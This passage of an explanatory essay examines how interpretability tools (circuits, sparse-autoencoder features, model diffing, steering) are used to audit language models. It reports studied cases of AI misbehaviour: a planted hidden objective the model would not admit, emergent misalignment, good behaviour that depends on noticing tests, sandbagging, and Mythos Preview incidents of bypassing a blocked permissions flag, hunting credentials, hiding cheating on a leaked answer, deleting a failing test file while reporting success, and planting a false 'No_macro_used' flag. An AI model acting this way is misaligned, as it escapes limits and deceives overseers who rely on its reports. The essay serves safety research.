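Circuits are more promising for narrower purposes. Rohin Shah, who works at Google DeepMind, suggested in the same discussion that interpretability could help explain warning shots, incidents in which a model has already done something alarming. Investigators would want to know whether the cause was deception, a badly specified goal or ignorance of a relevant fact. A graph for a single prompt suits this purpose because they would have a known output to explain and wouldn't need to cover every other situation.

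### Different circuits behind the same behaviour

More than one circuit may explain a model's behaviour. Suppose the chatbot misleads customers in five test conversations, and in all five the customer is in a hurry and no manager is copied in. A circuit that depends on the hurry and one that depends on the missing manager would explain the results equally well. More varied conversations could distinguish between them, but the problem can persist even with complete data about a network's behaviour. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues reported that in small networks, several circuits often account for the same behaviour, and several interpretations often fit each circuit.

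*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two four-unit networks whose inputs and outputs have exactly the same statistics at a chosen delay. In one network, the signal passes through all the other units, and in the other it follows a single path. No number of tests on inputs and outputs at that delay can distinguish the networks. But recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right answer after about 17 trials, and recording all four units does so after about four.

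The same thing happens in language models. He and colleagues tested six versions of GPT-2 on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". All six were right at least 98.9% of the time. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of attention heads whose outputs, when copied from a different sentence, make the model prefer that sentence's answer more than 90% of the time. The original GPT-2 needed three heads. The other five, which differed from each other only in their random starting point, needed two. In one of those five, under a stricter threshold of 95%, the number went from two to three and back during the second half of training, while accuracy hardly changed. An auditor would therefore have to check a circuit again after each round of training, even if the model's answers looked the same.

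In this case, though, the circuits were well defined. Each of the six models had only one smallest set among the heads the researchers examined closely. Interventions can evidently rule out many alternatives that behaviour alone can't, at least when the task is simple and the definition of a circuit is precise.

### What a limited number of experiments can establish

He and colleagues also ask which claims about a network's mechanism an experimenter can establish with finitely many tests. Their method produces a certificate, which is a rule for deciding when to stop testing and accept the claim. If the claim is false, the chance that the rule accepts it is at most α, whatever the true mechanism is and however long the experiment runs. They usually set α at 5%.

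The cost depends on how hard it is to distinguish the real mechanism from the nearest one that would make the claim false. If D is the average information per test that separates the two, a certificate that is sure to accept the true claim eventually needs, on average, at least

log(1/α) / D

tests. If D is 0, no amount of testing helps.

Consider the claim that a certain intervention succeeds more than 90% of the time. If its true success rate is p, then D = p log(p/0.9) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/0.1), and for α = 5% the minimum is:

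| True success rate | Tests needed, on average |
|---|---|
| 100% | 28 |
| 95% | 179 |
| 92.5% | 795 |
| 91% | about 5,200 |

Each time the gap to the threshold halves, checking a claim takes roughly four times as much work. Researchers usually test a circuit on a batch of prompts and report the score, which is risky close to the threshold. In the GPT-2 experiments, with many candidate circuits to choose from, this practice accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. The certificates accepted no such claim in 3,600 attempts.

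He and colleagues then applied the method to seven newer models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Before testing, they wrote down 223 claims about circuits and predicted how much testing each would take. They certified 220 of the claims, and the amount of testing fell within the predicted range in 89% of cases. The tasks were simple, such as recalling capital cities, and the circuits were sets of attention heads. But the method needs only a series of successes and failures, so it should also work for features.

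One audit tested the claim that removing a single direction from a model's activations prevents refusal on more than 90% of harmful requests. The researchers certified the claim for the five models that normally refuse most such requests, using 120 to 200 tests per model. Refusal rates fell from between 65% and 91% to 1.4% or less. Measuring the original rates alone would not have revealed that refusal depended on a single direction. The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if a refusal phrase appeared in its first twelve tokens, so the result doesn't show how harmful or useful the other answers were. It shows that refusal depends on the direction, but not which features set it or which later steps use it.

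One example is enough to prove that something exists, but the claim about deception features covers every feature, so the auditor has to test them all. The claim also needs a tolerance, since no finite number of tests can show that a feature never has any effect. If the auditor wants to certify that removing a feature changes fewer than 1% of answers, and removing it in fact changes none, the formula gives a minimum of 298 tests per feature. For ninety features, about the number on the published Sonnet list, that comes to roughly 27,000 tests. Testing every pair as well would take about 1.2 million more.

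Those numbers are manageable for a large company, but the certificate covers only the kind of prompts that the auditor drew. Even if the chatbot lies to conceal faults in one conversation in a million, the claim about fewer than 1% of answers is true and the certificate is correct. Certificates can replace vague confidence in a circuit with a known error rate, but not provide the worst-case assurance that first made enumerative safety attractive.

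### Features of the data and features of the model

A circuit check can also go wrong when the circuit is built from the wrong features. In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) distinguish features of the activations, which describe patterns in the numbers at a layer, from features of the model, which the model's later computations use. A method applied only to one layer's activations is likely to find the first kind.

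Activations can contain patterns that the model does not use. For example, a network could receive two numbers, x and y, and process them separately, even though they lie on a complicated curve in all its data. The curve would appear in the activations, and a sparse autoencoder might well learn features for its segments, but no later step in the network would use them.

Computation also leaves by-products in a network's activations. Suppose a network approximates x² with a weighted sum of the outputs of ten neurons. Only the direction in the ten-dimensional activations that gives this sum matters to the next layer. The other nine also vary with x, so a dictionary may contain features for them that have sensible labels. In a large model, thousands of such calculations overlap in the same layer. An auditor might then find a plausible deception feature that is only a by-product, with tangled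 connections to other features.

Several readers replied that steering or removing a feature shows whether the model uses it. Chughtai and Bushnaq accept that this gives some evidence, but point out that a direction close to the one the model uses would also pass this test. Others argued that a description in terms people understand is valuable even if the model divides things up differently. This is a fair point when an auditor wants leads, but a weaker one when the goal is to show that a path does not exist. Chughtai and Bushnaq do not regard their argument as conclusive, so they wrote "may be doomed" in the title.

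Attribution graphs do better than ordinary dictionaries here because the transcoders they use learn from what an MLP does to its input, not only from the input. Chughtai and Bushnaq consider transcoders a step in the right direction but expect the basic versions to have similar problems. For example, if a network only rotates the curve made by x and y, a transcoder could still learn features for segments of the curve.

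Their more radical suggestion is to decompose the model's weights instead of its activations, an approach called parameter decomposition. The researcher looks for components that add up to the full set of weights,

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

such that each component is simple and the model needs only a few of them for any one input. Each component would be a piece of the model's machinery, such as the part that recalls capital cities. The researcher would find the circuits directly, without first choosing features.

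Splitting a model's weights W into components could help with hidden behaviour, because the weights that produce a triggered lie exist even when the trigger is absent. Since the components have to add up to W, those weights must end up in one of them. But the researcher still uses inputs to work out when the model needs each component, so if none of those inputs contains the trigger, there may be nothing to separate the lying component from the rest.

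The main obstacle is that a model has far more weights than activations at any one layer. When Chughtai and Bushnaq wrote, the safety organisation Apollo Research was still developing the method, and one of its researchers described a related training objective as very brittle and painful to optimise. The first published results, later in 2025, came from toy networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew.

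## How audits have moved from a feature to a verdict

People who audit working models usually pick out a feature that looks relevant, change it, and see whether the model behaves differently, without first tracing a complete circuit. In the audits published so far, the verdict has depended far more on the resulting behaviour and the training data than on the feature's label.

### A planted objective and four teams

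An audit is easiest to judge when somebody has planted the fault. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with the hidden objective of writing whatever reward models would score highly, even if users would not want it. A reward model is a network that grades answers during training, and the model being trained can learn to exploit its flaws. The researchers invented about fifty flaws, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and described them in synthetic documents added to the training text. They then trained the model to exploit most of these flaws, and it exploited the rest too, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a set of habits. The model did not admit to this aim when asked.

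Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, using a mixture of SAEs, attempts to trick the model into revealing the problem, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model and read its answers, failed.

The fourth team lacked the training data as well as the weights, so this apparent success for tools that examine a model's internals may be partly due to the data. The data described the invented flaws at length, so an ordinary text search could lead a team to them. The game had only four teams, too few to separate the value of the SAEs from the value of the data.

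Suppose a team finds a feature that responds to documents about flawed reward models and is also active when the model adds chocolate to a recipe. The feature is a good lead because it connects a strange behavior to a possible reason, but alone it shows only that the model was trained on text about such flaws. A model trained on the same documents that never learned to exploit the flaws might well have the same feature. To find out whether this model had learned to exploit them, the team would have to check what it does with flaws it has encountered only in documents.

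### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

When a model has no planted answer for auditors to find, they need a way to narrow down millions of features. In model diffing, for example, they compare the model before and after some training and examine the features that changed.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used it to study why narrow training on bad examples can make a model behave badly in general. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice in a single field. When a user asked how to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice gave suggestions that included robbing a bank.

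Wang and colleagues started with a dictionary of 2.1 million features. They measured how much each feature's average activation on 44 test prompts rose after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 with the largest increases. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each one and selected the ten that produced the most misaligned answers while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent. Turning these features down made the fine-tuned models less misaligned.

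They numbered the features from largest increase to smallest. The ten features are numbers 10, 31, 55, 89, 249, 269, 274, 340, 401 and 573. Only one of them is in the top thirty, so the size of the increase was a poor guide on its own.

Labels would also have been a poor guide to which features mattered. Feature 10, the "toxic persona", had the strongest effect, and its label would worry an auditor. It is most active on speech by morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a persona. But the ten also include features labelled "understatement" and "first person narrative", which few auditors would have thought to test. An auditor who knew only that the toxic persona feature existed could have concluded no more than that GPT-4o can represent villains, which it could already do before the fine-tuning.

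The steering evidence is stronger here than in most of the experiments described earlier, because steering works in both directions and the feature had become more active without anyone forcing it. However, steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched that of any single feature. Wang and colleagues write that explaining how the features interact may require a deeper investigation, perhaps of circuits.

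"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" also suggests using the toxic persona feature as an early warning. In models trained on mixtures of good and bad data, the feature's activation rose substantially when only 5% of the data was bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was therefore a good indicator of bad training data, but declaring the model trained on the 5% mixture misaligned would have gone beyond the evidence, because it had not misbehaved in any way that the test could detect.

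In another experiment, different behavioural tests confirmed the warning. A model that the researchers had trained to cheat on coding problems also scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but its toxic persona feature was more active than before. Other tests showed that the model had become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, which the main test had missed.

Wang and colleagues describe their audit as fairly easy because they already knew what the misbehaviour was, another model could recognise it reliably, and the fine-tuning was brief. As a partial test of a harder case, they ranked the features again using only the fine-tuning data, without the prompts that reveal the misbehaviour. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. But they don't know how well the steering step, which they used to narrow a thousand features to ten, would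 work without a test for the misbehaviour.

### The replication in open models

Other researchers partly replicated the result in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they fine-tuned on bad medical advice. For each model, they took the average activation just before the answer begins and calculated how it had changed:

δ = average after fine-tuning − average before

They then ranked all 131,072 features in a dictionary by how closely each feature's direction dᵢ points along this change:

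cos(δ, dᵢ) = (δ · dᵢ) / (|δ| |dᵢ|)

The researchers kept the top 200 features and steered the model with each one while it answered 32 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. This test takes little compute, but a feature that makes the model prefer option A can distort the results. The researchers used the steering results, the labels and a language model's ratings to choose ten features per model, including ones for an evil persona, psychological manipulation and sadism. Removing the ten from a single layer significantly reduced the rate of misaligned answers without making the model incoherent. Some misaligned answers remained, so the ten features don't fully account for the misalignment.

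For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned Llama on good medical advice. To their surprise, the same features became more active in that model too, although the increase was smaller than in the model trained on bad advice. One of them guessed, with very low confidence, that chat training normally suppresses these features and that almost any further training weakens that suppression. Whatever the reason, an auditor who had only the list of increased features could have judged the model trained on good advice to be unsafe.

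A later study, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), sets up its comparison so that changes due only to the subject of the training data cancel out. It keeps the top 200 features for each subject, then selects among them by hand based on their written explanations, prioritizing those about jailbreaks, harmful content, deception and mockery. This saves work but relies on labels again. Similar selection in the OpenAI study might well have discarded the feature labeled "first person narrative" before anyone had steered with it.

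### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Researchers also used model diffing to find the best-studied case of a model representing that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the report published alongside the model, includes what the company believes was the first pre-release audit of a frontier model's internals.

The researchers compared a version of the model from partway through training with the final one. They used several sets of honeypots, which are invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, for example by giving it a chance to delete evidence. Four of the features that increased most were labeled "Fake or suspicious content", "Fictional content and entities", "Machine-generated text" and "Rationalism and AI safety". The same rankings included features for colons in data files, JavaScript code and Japanese characters.

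Anthropic suspected that the "fake or suspicious content" features helped the model to recognise artificial scenarios. The same label could also describe a feature that helps the model to spot fraud, in which case its growth would be good news. In its responses to one set of honeypots, the model called the situation a test over 80% of the time. The worry was that it behaved well because it had noticed the test, possibly even when it didn't mention it.

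To find out, the researchers suppressed 14 directions that might represent this awareness, one at a time. Ten were SAE features, and the other four came from pairs of prompts, such as one that calls a scenario fictional and one that calls it real. The table shows the share of responses in which the model took a misaligned action.

| Scenarios | Responses that mentioned a test | Misaligned, no suppression | Misaligned, with suppression | Claude Sonnet 4 |
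|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 synthetic honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0–9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
| 50 research-sabotage prompts | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not reported |

Suppressing any of the directions made the model mention testing less often in the synthetic honeypots. The most important control used ten random SAE features at the same strength, which had a smaller effect on mentions of testing and produced no misaligned actions. General damage from steering therefore probably doesn't explain the 8–9% rate of misaligned actions under the most effective directions. The research-sabotage result is much weaker, since one or a few bad responses out of 50 could easily be chance.

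In one honeypot, a gap in the company's logging gave the model a chance to delete files that incriminated it. Normally it refused and did not mention a test. When the researchers suppressed the direction that distinguishes testing from conversation, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. Anthropic takes this as suggestive evidence that unspoken awareness of testing contributed to the refusal. But the steered model also skipped the reasoning that usually comes before such an action, so the researchers allow that the intervention may simply have made it reason worse.

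A direction might also combine awareness of testing with good behaviour, so that suppressing it removes both. The researchers consider this less likely because neither the prompts nor the texts that activate the features concern ethics. This argument is reasonable, but it uses the features' labels to interpret an experiment meant to check those labels.

Anthropic's moderate verdict is that the model's good behaviour depends partly on awareness of being evaluated, and that this accounts for some but not all of the improvement over earlier models. Anthropic also reports finding no deception or secrecy features among those that changed, but says this doesn't rule out strategic deception. Another reason for caution is that model diffing reveals only changes, so a deception feature that was already active in the early version and stayed equally active would not have appeared in the ranking.

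### Suppressing the same awareness in later models

Anthropic has repeated the suppression experiment on later models, with varied results. In Claude Opus 4.6, suppression modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the company deploying the model. Anthropic suggested that the model might be more willing to help with misuse in real life than in tests. Alternatively, checking for signs of a test might be part of how the model recognises a misuse attempt, in which case it would also do this in real life. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi remarks that it should not be so difficult to test which explanation is right. He also notes that, on at least some measures, steering affected unspoken awareness of testing much less than spoken awareness. If so, the experiment may have changed what the model said about testing more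 than what it represented internally.

The card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic published in April 2026, reports a similar experiment on an early version of that model. Suppression again increased cooperation with misuse. Deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Claude Opus 4.7 followed later that month. According to All Things How, suppression increased its deceptive behaviour more than it had in earlier models, and Anthropic had not fully resolved the question before releasing the model.

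These experiments also require a way to detect unspoken awareness. For Mythos Preview, the researchers used an activation verbalizer, a version of the model they trained to describe activations in words. Its descriptions suggested some awareness of evaluation, mostly unspoken, in 7.6% of the model's turns in automated audits. In transcripts of real use inside the company, unspoken awareness appeared in about 0.3% of turns. A separate probe for the same concept agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. The researchers illustrated their findings with cases that both methods had flagged, which makes each case more convincing but gives little indication of how often either method is right.

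Outside Anthropic, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, studied the concept in Llama-3.3-70B. Their best general probe distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC of 0.82. They then instructed the model to do badly on questions about hazardous subjects, which is known as sandbagging, and tried to undo this by steering. They scored each attempt by how much of the lost accuracy it recovered:

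recovery = (accuracy with steering − 15.6%) / (58.6% − 15.6%)

Here 15.6% is the accuracy when sandbagging and 58.6% is the normal accuracy. Converting their results back into accuracy gives:

| Intervention | Recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with the probe's direction | Under 5% | Under 18% |
| Steering with a feature for Japanese emoticons | 21.8% | 25.0% |
| Steering with the best SAE feature | 25% | 26.4% |
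| Telling the model in the prompt that it is deployed | 83% | 51.3% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that relevant SAE features can partly uncover sandbagging. But steering with the best of these features raised accuracy only to about 25%, the score expected from random guessing on four-option questions, and steering with the emoticon feature did the same. Adding one plain sentence to the prompt raised accuracy far more. The steering may only have stopped the model from choosing wrong answers on purpose, without bringing back its knowledge.

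The model in this experiment was also following an instruction to underperform, and steering did not remove that instruction. Its sandbagging may not have depended on evaluation awareness, so the weak effect of steering along the probe's direction is poor evidence that this awareness does not affect models that have not been told to sandbag.

### How Anthropic found the concealment features in Mythos Preview

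The Claude Mythos Preview card goes further than the Sonnet 4.5 card by using features to interpret the model's reasoning in particular incidents, which come from early versions of the model.

Many of them came from a monitoring system that Anthropic ran during training. The researchers started with a list of concepts, including deception, reward hacking and distress, and found SAE features for each. The system flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% of a comparison set. Another Claude model then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups in which the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a deceitful character. People read the most worrying of the remaining transcripts.

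A flag alone therefore means very little. If about 1% of ordinary transcripts would exceed the threshold for any one feature, about 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) would exceed at least one threshold in a set of fifty unrelated features. Auditors separate presence from use almost entirely by sorting the flagged transcripts according to what the model did in them.

### From an active feature to a claim about reasoning

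Anthropic's wording varies a good deal between incidents, as these four show:

| Incident | Features active | What the model did | Anthropic's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing credentials | Security risks, unsafe code | Tried to extract credentials from another program's memory | It was aware that this might be unsafe, with no clear evidence that it knew it was wrong |
| A blocked permissions flag | Evasion, secrecy, policy violation | Agreed with the block, then wrote a workaround | It represented getting round a check, but not that doing so was wrong |
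| Files it could not delete | Guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing | Emptied the files instead | It represented ignoring the restriction as morally wrong |
| A leaked answer | Cheating, avoiding suspicion, strategic manipulation | Used the answer and widened its error range to look less suspicious | It covered up its cheating |

The interpretation of the leaked-answer incident is the best supported, because a reader who knew nothing about features would have reached the same verdict from the transcript. In it, the model wrote that its range should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

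The claim about guilt has much less evidence. The deletion tool was missing because of a bug in the training scenario, and emptying the files was a valid solution. The card reports no steering with this feature in this incident. A feature with that label might respond to moral wrongdoing or, more generally, to text in which someone does something they were not supposed to do, and the stronger reading depends on taking the label literally.

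For the permissions flag, secrecy and evasion features were active although the text never mentioned concealment. The researchers also used the activation verbalizer, which described the model as treating the workaround as legitimate, and Anthropic adopted this milder reading. From the features alone, one might have concluded that the model was knowingly deceiving its overseers. One method corrected another here, but the correction is not very secure because the researchers warn that the verbalizer can make up details.

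The card is also inconsistent about what an inactive feature means. In the leaked-answer incident, the model first saw the answer because its database query was too broad. No worrying features were active as it wrote the query, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that the mistake was genuine. In another incident, the model deleted a test file that its changes had broken and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer's descriptions kept referring to a grader, but the researchers found no SAE feature for awareness of one. They suspect the dictionary was too small to include it. Both explanations are plausible, but a dictionary that lacks a feature for grader awareness could also lack one for planning an "accidental" leak.

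The researchers also acknowledge that they did not test whether this hidden awareness of a grader affected what the model did, so these cases show that the concept was present but not that the model used it. In one case, the model used macros after being told not to, and put a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True" at the top of its script. Anyone who reads the script can see the false statement. The verbalizer's output adds that the model's motive was to fool a checker, which is believable but untested.

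### What happened when researchers changed the features

The researchers ran experiments on the search for credentials, and the results would surprise someone who had relied on the feature labels. Turning up the feature for unsafe and risky code made the model search for credentials less, because it more often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. Turning the feature down also reduced the searching, but in that case the idea of searching didn't come up and the model went about the task in the ordinary way.

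In some other settings, a moderate increase in a feature of this kind led to more of the bad behaviour, but a larger increase led to refusals. Anthropic thinks these features represent both the idea of the forbidden action and its badness, so that a small increase brings the idea to mind and a large one triggers something like guilt. Testing only one steering strength could therefore have suggested either that the feature causes the misbehaviour or that it prevents it.

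The researchers also studied destructive actions, such as the model deleting files the user had not asked it to delete. Directions for feeling peaceful or relaxed made these actions more likely, apparently because the model deliberated less, while directions for frustration and paranoia made them less likely. An inventory search for dangerous concepts would have led an auditor to expect the opposite effects.

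Other people described the results less carefully. The newsletter kenhuangus writes that the internal analysis "confirmed what the behavior implied". TechRadar describes a model that appeared to reason strategically and then hide its actions from the user. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* includes the concealment features among its evidence that such models are harder to control. All three accounts have a basis in the card, but Anthropic found the cover-ups in a few rare cases and had not observed them in the final version of the model.

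Anthropic's later cards also give overall verdicts on alignment risk. *Claude Opus 4.8* quotes the company's assessment that the risk for that model was still "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties.

### How much weight such findings can bear

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI or give much higher confidence than other methods. Current tools leave part of a model's activations unexplained, and failing to find deception does not show that there is none. He doesn't think testing behaviour can provide high confidence either. He recommends using interpretability as one imperfect safeguard among several, and to work out why a model has done something strange.

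Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Nanda describe a more basic difficulty. To measure how good a deception detector is, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and the three argue that such examples are lacking. Calling a statement deceptive implies that the model believes something else and is trying to mislead someone. But a model told to lie may only be playing a part, and a model that says something false without being prompted to may be confused. They discuss several workarounds, which they consider useful but insufficient.

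In the Mythos Preview incidents, Anthropic can say that a concealment feature was active during a cover-up, but to measure how often the feature correctly indicates a cover-up, someone would have to identify cover-ups without using it. Cover-ups are easiest to identify when the model writes down what it is doing, but the feature isn't needed in those cases.

Researchers who rely on these tools mostly make a narrower case for them. Wang and colleagues say their study made them more optimistic about SAEs, because the dictionary immediately gave them hypotheses to test and they made faster progress than with simpler methods. Anthropic values the Sonnet 4.5 experiments for revealing a possible gap between how a model behaves in tests and in use. Its monitoring of Mythos Preview also led it to fix some problems in the training environments. Anthropic never trained the model directly on the feature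 activations, presumably because that could teach a model to misbehave without activating the features.

For these purposes, a feature can be wrong fairly often and still be useful. Checking a false alarm takes only the time needed to read a transcript, and a true alarm can lead to a broken training environment that thousands of ordinary tests missed. Errors have much more serious consequences if a company releases a model because its deception features did not activate. Nanda's objection applies fully in that case, and Anthropic acknowledged the problem when it said of Sonnet 4.5 that finding no deception features did not rule out deception.
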